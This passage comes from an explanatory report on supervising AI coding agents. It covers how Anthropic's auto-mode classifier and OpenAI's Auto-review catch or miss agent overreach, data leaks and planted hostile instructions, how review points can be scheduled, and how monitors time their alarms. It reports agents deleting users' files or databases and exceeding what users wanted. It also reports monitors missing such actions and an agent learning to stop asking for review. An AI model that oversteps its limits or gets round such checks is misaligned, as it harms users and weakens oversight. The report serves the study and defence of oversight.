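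The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Leaving out the results keeps hostile text on a web page from swaying the decision, but also withholds evidence the classifier might need. At the web shop's step 22, it would have an instruction to remove duplicates and a command that appears to do so, but not the customer records, so it would probably allow the deletion. At step 39, the default rules stop the agent from deleting a database it didn't create unless the user has named that database, and the shop's instruction may well name it.

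Users can also state limits in the conversation, such as "don't touch the old database until I've checked the deletions". The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit until the user lifts it, even if the agent concludes that the check has happened. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, which can remove the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

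Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instruction calls for them. Since answers quickly become less useful once work has started, users of auto mode should settle open questions in the plan.

### Trading misses for fewer false alarms

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged and can let it through. In March 2026 Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

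| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage lets more of the dangerous actions through, but the arithmetic used for drug alerts shows why Anthropic accepts that. Suppose again that 1 action in 200 is wrong, so 20,000 actions include 100 wrong ones. The first stage alone would catch 93 of them and block about 1,690 harmless actions, so only 1 block in 19 would be correct. Both stages together would catch 83 and block about 80 harmless actions, so about half the blocks would be correct. The second stage therefore lets through 10 more wrong actions but avoids about 1,600 false alarms. OpenAI made a similar trade in its automatic code reviewer because people bypass a check that raises too many false alarms.

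The 17% is a rough figure based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Later results look better, but they come from different tests. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, which Anthropic had picked because they were clearly dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also spent two weeks attacking the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

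### Auto-review starts from a sandbox

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can edit only certain folders and by default can't reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex manual, a second agent reviews only the first agent's requests to do something the sandbox doesn't allow.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second agent, which allowed 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

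The second agent sees more than Anthropic's classifier does, including the first agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls. In principle it could find the married couple among the web shop's records, although it is meant to spot dangerous actions, not to test a rule about duplicates. The extra material doesn't always help, since Anthropic's classifier got worse at catching overreach when given it.

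After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means, and to either find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the second agent reviews it again and may still deny it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the second agent allowed 99.1% of the requests users had approved in real work at OpenAI. That is a good measure of how rarely the agent obstructs users, but not of how often it decides correctly, since people also approve dangerous requests. The agent denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but its cases were real, so the two figures don't show which check is better.

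Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare OpenAI's Auto-review directly with Anthropic's auto mode. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each 10 times. Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Three Claude models in auto mode resisted every attack. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the checks off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

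### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Those working on live systems, where mistakes are more likely to cause production-level harm, may have preferred manual approval, which would raise its rate.

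The flagging could also create a gap by itself. Suppose 10,000 sessions run in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The comparison may also make auto mode look worse than it is, since auto mode lets the agent work for longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. Anthropic could find out which mode is safer by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and grading a sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

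OpenAI has offered less evidence. In July 2026 its employee Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files, most often when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was in use. This is what we would expect if the protections work, but we can't tell how much they help without knowing how many people used each mode.

### Actions a person should still review

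Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement on running with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, a person has to catch more than 83% to do better. Paid testers caught 13.6%, and the volunteers with the most informative prompt blocked about 76% of unsafe requests. These figures come from different sets of actions, so they are only roughly comparable, but few people who approve commands between other tasks are likely to reach 83%.

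Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes personally. Ask rules make this practical because they trigger a prompt even in auto mode. The web shop could keep prompts for steps 34 and 39 and leave routine commands to the classifier. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, which limits the damage from anything the classifier misses.

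### Learning from a developer's past decisions

Developers differ in what they want to check. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from each developer when to stop for review. Firm rules apply first, and then a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much code it affects, earlier approvals and refusals, and the agent's stated confidence. The model updates its weights after every decision the developer makes.

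In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer. Actions in between ran at once but went on a list for the developer to inspect afterwards. Inspecting actions afterwards makes sense when they are easy to undo, but Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account, so an irreversible action could run before the developer reviews it.

The main test used simulated developers and 11 code changes. Another model judged that a cautious developer would want to approve four of the changes and that a permissive developer would not want to approve any.

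| Simulated developer | Agent | Needed check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written preferences | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written preferences | None needed | 0 |

Each row is a single run, and Hedwig had already trained on 60 simulated decisions. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. It shows that Hedwig responds to a developer's history, but not that real developers would catch more mistakes with it.

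Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90% of its proposals, although Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so someone who clicks through without reading could easily reach that threshold. Shukla and colleagues partly guard against this by also recording how carefully developers review changes and letting them withdraw trust for a particular part of the code. The agent's confidence is a weak signal too, since the web shop's agent would presumably be confident in its rule about duplicates.

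### When the agent chooses whether to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, instead study an agent that learns when to ask. At each step, an existing AI model proposes an action. The agent then chooses whether to act or ask, and the reviewer, without knowing that choice, decides whether to trust or oversee.

| | Reviewer trusts | Reviewer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action runs | The action runs |
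| Agent asks | The action runs | The reviewer can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The main result says that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the reviewer can't lose by it. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that each player's long-run value V splits into a shared part Φ and a private part U that the player's own choices can't affect:

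V(agent) = Φ + U(agent), where U(agent) depends only on the reviewer's choices

V(reviewer) = Φ + U(reviewer), where U(reviewer) depends only on the agent's choices

When the agent switches from asking to acting, its private part stays the same, so any gain it makes is a gain in Φ, which the reviewer shares. The second assumption, called ask-burden, is that the reviewer's private part doesn't fall when the agent asks less. So if the agent gains by switching, the reviewer's total can't fall.

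One way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Anything that helps the agent then also helps the reviewer. The reward is hard to write, though, because someone has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe, and nobody at the web shop would have thought to list deleting a customer's spouse.

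The result also takes the reviewer's behaviour as given. If the reviewer always trusts, asking changes nothing and leaves both players slightly worse off, so the agent does better by never asking. The reviewer then gains nothing by overseeing. Neither player can improve the outcome alone, and unsafe actions keep running. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight exists whenever any safe arrangement does, but this doesn't guarantee that the players will find it. An agent that learned from a reviewer who approves everything by reflex could reasonably stop asking.

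The players found a good arrangement in a test on simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at nearly the same rates. But the overseer was also a language model, so the test doesn't show how people would behave. The game also gives the overseer no way to stop an agent that has chosen to act. Auto mode and Auto-review don't depend on the agent choosing to ask, because the harness or the sandbox can hold the action.

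### What the reviewer no longer sees

All these arrangements leave the reviewer with less practice. In OpenAI's illustration, three of 10,000 actions led to a question. A reviewer who gets so few questions has little chance to learn what the agent normally does, and may have to judge an action in a run they haven't been following. In a survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of 21 experienced software engineers worried about losing their understanding of their own code. After automation took over direct control, pilots also became more likely to miss the moment to step in.

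Reviewers may also come to assume that whatever passes the check is safe. Overman and Bayati name two ways people can unintentionally lose control of an AI system: they can trust it more than it deserves, or face decisions too numerous or complex to oversee. An automatic check eases the second problem but may worsen the first.

In the example with 20,000 actions, the check allows 19,837, of which 17 are wrong. The error rate falls from 1 in 200 before the check to about 1 in 1,170 among the allowed actions. But a reviewer who inspected 500 of the allowed actions would have about a 65% chance of finding no mistakes, and could easily conclude that the check catches everything.

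Even a perfect check would only test whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer needs to know more than that. The web shop did ask the agent to remove duplicates, so step 22 could correctly pass the check and still delete a real customer's record. Before step 39, someone has to compare the deleted records with what the shop meant by a duplicate.

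## Spacing review points through a long run

A reviewer can make that comparison only if the run pauses, and the web shop's run could pause after any of its 40 steps. Most steps are fine, so reviewing every one would waste the reviewer's time. If the only review comes at the end, a mistake at step 6 can spoil 35 steps of work before anyone sees it.

### The square-root rule

Suppose each review costs c, each step goes wrong with chance q, and each step the agent has to redo costs r (a cost here, not the probability it stood for earlier). If the reviewer checks every k steps, each step carries c/k of the cost of a review. The chance of a mistake in an interval is about qk. On average the mistake falls halfway through, so it spoils about k/2 steps. That adds qk × rk/2 per interval, or qrk/2 per step:

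Cost per step = c/k + qrk/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where they are equal:

k = √(2c / qr)

With c = 60 seconds, q = 0.02 and r = 30 seconds, k is √200, or about 14 steps. Reviewing and redoing then take about 8.5 seconds per step, compared with about 60 seconds for reviewing every step and 13.5 seconds for a single review at the end of 40 steps.

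c includes only the fixed part of a review, such as the disruption of stopping other work and the time needed to recall what the agent was doing. The time spent reading each step doesn't affect the spacing, because the reviewer reads every step once wherever the pauses fall. Time spent searching for a known mistake does affect the spacing. If the reviewer rereads the interval from its start at 10 seconds per step, that adds about k/2 steps of reading per mistake, so r is effectively 40 seconds and k drops to about 12.

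The derivation requires qk to be small. Here qk is 0.28, while the true chance of at least one mistake in 14 steps is 25%, so the approximation is tolerable. How much the agent has to redo matters more. The rule assumes the agent can go back to the step just before the mistake, but if the harness saves its work only at review points, the agent has to redo the whole interval. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for that case, which gives an interval of 9 steps for the web shop.

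Zhao and colleagues also tested their formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5% of steps wrong, and a program checked each segment. The formula predicted that the most efficient intervals would be 4, 8 and 16 steps for three different levels of resources used per check, and the measurements agreed. However, the program found every mistake, which a human reviewer won't do.

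### Where the rule comes from

The square root comes from computer operators who had to decide how often to save a program's state in case the machine crashed. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived this rule:

Time between saves = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Young applied his formula to an IBM computer that failed every 14.72 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save, and got an interval of 21 minutes between saves. The web shop's agent makes a mistake about every 50 steps, or every 25 minutes, and a review takes one minute. For the agent, the formula gives about seven minutes between reviews, which is the same 14 steps.

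A crash destroys the work done since the last save, whereas an agent's mistake spoils the work done until the next review. Either way, the average loss is half an interval of work. But Young assumed that operators notice a failure at once, which is reasonable for a crash but wrong for a bad rule about duplicates. Young also admitted that real failures often come in clusters, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Agents' mistakes probably cluster too, since one misunderstanding can produce several.

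### How exact the spacing has to be

The estimate of the error rate doesn't need to be very precise. Under the square-root rule, an estimate that is off by a factor of four makes the interval off by a factor of two, and an interval half or twice the best length raises the overhead by only 25%.

A simple fixed threshold can therefore do well. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that has made 10 tool calls or worked for five minutes must review its own results before reporting back. With 30-second steps, 10 tool calls take five minutes. If the web shop's reviewer used this interval, the cost would be about 6% above the minimum.

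*RippleCP* (2026) found something similar in a pilot with coding agents that crashed and had to recover. Nearly all the benefit came from having a saved state at all, rather than from choosing where in the run to save it. Crashes are easier to recover from than mistakes because the saved state is usually sound.

### Horvitz's rule for a single decision

The square-root rule treats all steps alike. An older approach weighs one decision at a time. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It could do nothing, ask, or go ahead and open the calendar. If p is the chance that the user wants the service, then:

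Expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The program calculates the expected values of acting, doing nothing and asking from p, the probability that the action is wanted, and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the action is wanted and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.3 if it is wanted and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 if it is wanted and 0.9 if not. Doing nothing is then best when p is below about 17%, asking is best between about 17% and 82%, and acting is best above that.

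An agent could use the same rule to decide whether to stop before a particular step, but the rule leaves out what happens afterwards. In a long run, a mistake that gets through now spoils later steps, and a review now leaves less work to search through at the next review.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, extend the calculation to a whole run. They began by watching eight people use three commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, they mostly followed the same four stages:

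- Confirm: look at the current result and decide whether it is right.
- Diagnose: if it isn't, go through the steps in order until the first wrong one turns up.
- Correct: tell the agent what to fix.
- Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step on.

The model puts a time on each stage and looks for the schedule with the lowest expected total. Suppose the reviewer has verified everything up to step i and the next review comes after step j. Let V(i) be the lowest expected time still to come from step i. Then:

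T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(the first mistake is at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

V(i) = the smallest T(i, j) over all possible j

Confirming always takes the reviewer some effort, whether or not there is a mistake. If all the steps are right, the run continues from j. If the first mistake is at step m, the reviewer inspects every step up to m and corrects the mistake. The agent then redoes steps m to j, and the last verified step is now m−1. The chance that the first mistake is at m is the chance that every step from i+1 to m−1 succeeds, multiplied by the chance that m fails.

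V appears on both sides of the equation, so the solution starts at the end of the run, where no steps remain and V is zero. It then works backwards one step at a time, trying every possible position for the next review. The equation leaves out the time to correct a mistake, because someone has to correct each mistake no matter when the reviews take place.

Building the best schedule from the best schedules for shorter stretches is an older idea. In *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, Toueg and Babaoğlu (1983) used it to decide where a program should save its state in a chain of tasks with different lengths and failure rates, although they worked forwards from the first task. They also pointed out that a program can't stop at certain points, such as the middle of a database transaction. Likewise, the web shop shouldn't schedule a review halfway through switching databases.

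### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each cost one unit. The table shows the expected remaining cost for each possible next review point, assuming reviews follow the best schedule after that.

| Verified so far | Next review after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
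|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| Step 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Steps 1–2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| Steps 1–3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| Steps 1–4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The solver fills in the bottom row first. To see how the top row works, take a first review after step 2. Confirming costs 1. There is a 0.49 chance that both steps are right, which leaves 3.22. There is a 0.30 chance that step 1 is wrong. Inspecting one step and redoing two then costs 3, and the reviewer has still verified nothing. There is a 0.21 chance that only step 2 is wrong, which also costs 3 and leaves 5.48:

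V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × [3 + V(0)] + 0.21 × [3 + 5.48]

This gives V(0) = 7.51. If all goes well, the reviews come after steps 2 and 5, so the two unreliable steps are checked early and the three more reliable ones run without interruption. If the first review finds that step 2 was wrong, the next comes after step 3.

Reviewing every step would cost 8.96 units, and reviewing only at the end would cost 9.68. The best schedule saves 16% and 22% respectively.

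### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image, and cooked in the video game Overcooked. They supervised each task twice with different content, once with the model's review points and once with a single review at the end. Both versions contained a planted error at the same stage. A seventh trial had no error.

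With intermediate reviews, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate reviews and seven preferred a single review at the end.

The benefit of intermediate reviews depended heavily on where the error was. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

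The experiment compared these schedules only with a single review at the end, so it doesn't show that they beat approving every step. The researchers tested more frequent reviews only in simulations, where they varied the number of reviews and placed them at random. Their own schedule slightly outperformed the best random one in all three tasks. But the simulations rely on the same assumptions as the model, and the narrow margin is another sign that exact placement matters little.

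The planted errors also make intermediate reviews look more useful than they are. Every pair of trials used to calculate the 13.54% figure contained an error. At the step success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of shopping and image-editing runs would have no errors, and extra reviews would only make those runs longer.

Most of the time saved was the agent's execution time, which made up 78% of the average trial. Intermediate reviews cut diagnosis time by 17%, only about four seconds, and participants spent more time confirming, so their own work may not have shrunk at all. Someone who does other things while the agent runs would gain less than these participants, who had nothing else to do.

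The assumed success rates, such as 87.5% per step for shopping, reflect agents that finished only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents have since improved a great deal. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, a success rate of 99% per step leaves just one review, at the end.

### When the reviewer misses the mistake

In the model, Zhou assumes that a reviewer who looks for an error finds it. Zhou's early observations cast doubt on that, since participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as an error. In the other three, participants noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it, and never found the first bad step.

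The square-root rule can allow for this. Let d be the chance that a review catches a mistake made since the last one, and suppose a missed mistake has the same chance of discovery at each later review. It then takes 1/d reviews on average to catch it. The first of these comes half an interval after the mistake, and each later one adds a full interval, so the mistake spoils k(1/d − ½) steps:

Cost per step = c/k + qrk(1/d − ½)

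k = √(c / [qr(1/d − ½)])

| Catch rate | Best interval | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 steps | 8.5 seconds |
| 50% | 8 steps | 14.7 seconds |
| 13.6% | 4 steps | 31.4 seconds |

The last row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's test of approval prompts. A planned review should have a higher catch rate, but nobody has measured how much higher.

Less reliable reviewers should review more often, up to a point. Shorter intervals don't bring the cost down to what it would be with a more reliable reviewer, and they add to the repetition that makes people careless. Improving each review may help more than adding another. The lowest achievable cost depends on c(1/d − ½), where c is the cost of one review and d is its catch rate, so doubling the length of each review breaks even if it raises the catch rate from 50% to 80%.

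The formula also overestimates the chance that a later review will catch an error an earlier one missed. In Zhou's model, once the reviewer has verified a step, later searches start after it. If the web shop's reviewer approves the work at step 14 without noticing the rule from step 6, a later search will start at step 15.

Designers of supercomputers face the same danger with silent errors, which corrupt data without causing a crash. If the machine saves its state after such an error, the saved copy is bad too. In *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (2017), Cavelan, Raina and colleagues therefore combine quick checks that catch some errors with a thorough check before every save. If a quick check halfway through an interval catches half of the errors that have occurred by then, an error wastes 87.5% of the interval's work on average, compared with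 100% without the quick check and 75% if the quick check were perfect. An agent's reviewer could similarly check the work quickly from time to time and reserve careful reading for the points where the harness makes a backup.

Some mistakes are invisible at first, no matter how often anyone checks. In the web shop, the rule from step 6 has no effect on the data until step 22, so a review after step 14 could catch the mistake only if the agent had written the rule down. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, show that when errors take a very long time to detect, the best interval between saves is at least as long as that delay. Similarly, it makes sense to delay a review until the result of a risky decision is visible, and then check promptly.

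### Estimating how reliable each step is

Using the model requires a success rate for each step, which an agent's overall benchmark score doesn't provide. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes dividing a task into stages, such as finding the bug or passing the tests, each with a clear criterion for success. Evaluators then start the agent at each stage with the earlier work done correctly and count how often it succeeds.

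Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate as the run goes on. Suppose the web shop begins with an estimate equivalent to 49 successes and one failure, so q is 2%. If a review of the first 10 steps finds two mistakes, the tally becomes 57 successes and three failures, q rises to 5%, and the best interval falls from 14 steps to 9.

Missed mistakes count as successes unless someone rechecks a sample of the approved steps. Without that check, a reviewer who catches half the mistakes will estimate the mistake rate q at about half its true value, and the schedule will space reviews further apart when they should be closer together.

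*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that instead has a language model review the agent's progress and set the time of the next review, sooner if the run looks uncertain and later if it looks stable. This would help when an agent is visibly struggling, but the web shop's agent would look stable while applying the wrong rule.

A forecast based on the average error rate can be accurate even when error rates vary sharply from one state to another, as they did in Zhao's arithmetic test. The model selected a check every four steps and predicted that each chain would use the equivalent of 25.2 model calls, which matched the measured figure.

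### Steps that the agent can't redo

The most serious gap in these models is that they measure a mistake by the time it takes to redo the work. That measure doesn't work for a mistaken email sent to every customer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, as future work, mandatory reviews for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

Under the square-root rule, the web shop would review after about steps 13, 26 and 40. That leaves seven unreviewed steps before the email at step 34, with a 13% chance that at least one is wrong. If such a mistake would cause $1,000 of harm through the email, a review after step 33 that catches 50% of mistakes saves about $66 on average. At $60 an hour, the review costs $1. Even if only one mistake in 20 affected the email, the review would save more than it costs. The review also covers the work that led up to the email, which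 an approval prompt for the email alone does not.

The shop can schedule reviews after steps 33 and 38, immediately before its irreversible steps, and use the rule to place the rest. The first 33 steps are long enough for one more review. Placing it halfway through them would minimize the expected time, but placing it after step 22 adds only 18 seconds and lets the reviewer see which records the agent deleted.

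| Reviews after steps | Expected time for reviewing and redoing |
|---|---|
| Every step | 40 min |
| 40 | 9 min |
| 13, 26, 40 | 5 min 40 s |
| 22, 33, 38, 40 | 7 min 10 s |

These times assume a perfect reviewer and leave out any lasting harm. The last schedule takes 90 seconds longer than the quickest one, but the reviewer sees the deleted records three times before step 39 destroys the only backup. If each review has a 50% chance of catching a wrong deletion, the deletion would still get past all three one time in eight, and more often if the same thing makes it look right each time.

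## Stopping a run that is going wrong

Planned reviews can miss a wrong deletion, but the reviewer may still notice it between reviews by glancing at the log, or a monitor may raise an alarm. Someone then has to decide whether to stop the run. Interrupting helps only if the problem is already visible, intervening improves the outcome, and the run stops before the harm is permanent.

People interrupt agents more as they gain experience with them. Anthropic published a study of Claude Code use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each action,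 experienced users seem to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

Experienced users may plausibly be more watchful, but the rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% doesn't show that they are. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt to stop a bad command that they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Experienced users may also set longer tasks. If an interruption is equally likely at every step, making turns nearly twice as long is enough to raise the rate from 5% to 9%. The figures also don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent anything.

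### Whether the trouble shows early

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon automatic methods can tell a failing run from a successful one. It used 376 recorded attempts to fix software bugs and 660 customer-service runs involving airlines and shops. Each method gave a run a risk score after seeing the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it, or all of it. The study rated each method by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect method earns 1.

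A quarter of the way through the coding runs, the best method scored 0.81. At the same point in the customer-service runs, the best score was about 0.64, and it rose only to about 0.67 with the complete run. No method reached 0.70, the researchers' threshold for an early warning, at any point in the customer-service runs.

If the risk scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.81 means that an alarm that goes off on 10% of the good coding runs would catch only about 48% of the bad ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an alarm for the customer-service runs would catch about 21% of the bad ones.

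The coding result probably also overstates how well the methods work. Failed coding runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and a flexible curve fitted to run size alone scored 0.79 at the same point. A quarter of a 20-step run is 5 steps and a quarter of a 60-step run is 15, so the size of the first quarter reveals the run's final length. At step 5 of a live run, a monitor can't determine whether the run is a quarter done or nearly over. Zhao and colleagues warn that their result doesn't amount to an alarm that could go off at a given time.

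Some failures are hard to locate even after the run has ended. The same researchers gave eleven language models 126 complete records of failed runs and asked them to find the step with the decisive mistake. The best model picked the same step as human annotators in 45% of cases. Two newer models, tested separately, did so in between 45% and 50% of cases.

### Measuring how late an alarm is

A monitor can flag most bad runs and still be useless if it flags them at the wrong moment. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of timing. All start from the first step where the agent does something harmful that its task doesn't authorise, such as leaking data or giving itself more privileges.

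Early intervention rate = bad runs flagged between 0 and 3 steps after the first bad step / all bad runs flagged

Intervention gap = the average of (step flagged − first bad step)

Tokens saved = text from the flagged step onward / text from the first bad step onward

The last measure averages over runs flagged at or after the first bad step. It is counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and shows how much of the bad part of a run the alarm could prevent. A negative gap means the alarm tends to go off before anything has gone wrong. An alarm that goes off that early does not count toward the early intervention rate, because it reacted to something harmless.

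The researchers tested four monitors on 108 bad runs and 108 matching harmless ones. Each monitor received one proposed action at a time, before the action ran.

| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that judges each step | 95.4% | 89% | −0.4 steps | 5.6% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | −5.0 steps | 77.8% |
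| Text patterns, with unclear cases sent to the model | 75.9% | 40% | −2.7 steps | 44.4% |
| 23 kinds of fixed constraint | 24.1% | 8% | −5.3 steps | 25.0% |

The text patterns flagged nearly as many bad runs as the language model, but their timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would score 24%. Within the three-step window, the model would flag about 85 out of 100 bad runs and the patterns about 20.

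Even the model's alarms would mostly be false if bad runs were rare. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of its alarms would be correct if 8.1% of runs were bad. With the same error rates, about 1 alarm in 13 would be correct if only 1 run in 200 were bad.

The three-step window also doesn't account for harm done before the alarm. Suppose the web shop's email at step 34 contains a wrong link and a monitor flags the run at step 35. The alarm counts as early, and if all steps are equally long, it saves six sevenths of the tokens from step 34 onward. But every customer already has the email. An alarm can prevent the harm from an irreversible action only if it holds the action before it runs.

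Felicia and colleagues had language models write these synthetic runs from descriptions of 127 kinds of incident, and told the models to make each run depart from the task at a particular step. Failures in real runs may begin less abruptly. At the web shop, the first bad step could be the adoption of the rule at step 6 or the deletion at step 22, so an alarm at step 15 is either nine steps late or seven steps early.

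### Three people and one run

People also disagree about where to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three trained annotators mark a recorded run in which an agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy program. For each action, they could say that the agent should pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what it was confused about. All three had the same written instructions to treat intervention as the exception.

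The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The two who agreed most shared three flagged actions, compared with about one expected by chance. Another pair shared none. Krippendorff's alpha for all three was 0.047, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also disagreed about what to do, since one annotator used "clarify" for 13 of 15 flags and never used "pause".

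This is a single run with three annotators, so it can't establish how much people disagree in general. The instructions may also have been hard to follow. One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions for clarification and had to start again after a clearer briefing. And the agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so it may never have needed an interruption.

The annotators who marked the first bad step in *StepShield* agreed much more closely, with a score of 0.82 on a related scale. They were looking for a deliberately planted violation, while Modgil's annotators had to judge when an honest struggle had gone on too long. A team can probably agree on a rule like "stop if the agent touches the payment records", but reviewers will interpret "stop if the agent seems lost" differently.

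Modgil also tested automatic triggers, including one that estimated the agent's "frustration" from its failures and raised an alarm above a fixed level. In five runs, the estimate crossed that level after 12 to 21 actions and stayed above it, so the trigger fired on 39% to 80% of actions. The first version of the paper attributed this to the agents accumulating frustration faster than it faded. An erratum in the second version withdraws that explanation because the software never let the estimate fade during these tests. None of its rules could register a recovery either, although the agents used language that suggested one at 21 of 218 steps. The erratum does not change the firing rates or the disagreement among the annotators.

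The corrected result is still useful to anyone building an alarm. In a long enough run, an error count that only goes up will cross any threshold, and the alarm will then stay on whatever the agent does. An alarm needs a way to turn off when the agent recovers.

### Replaying a run to see whether stepping in helps

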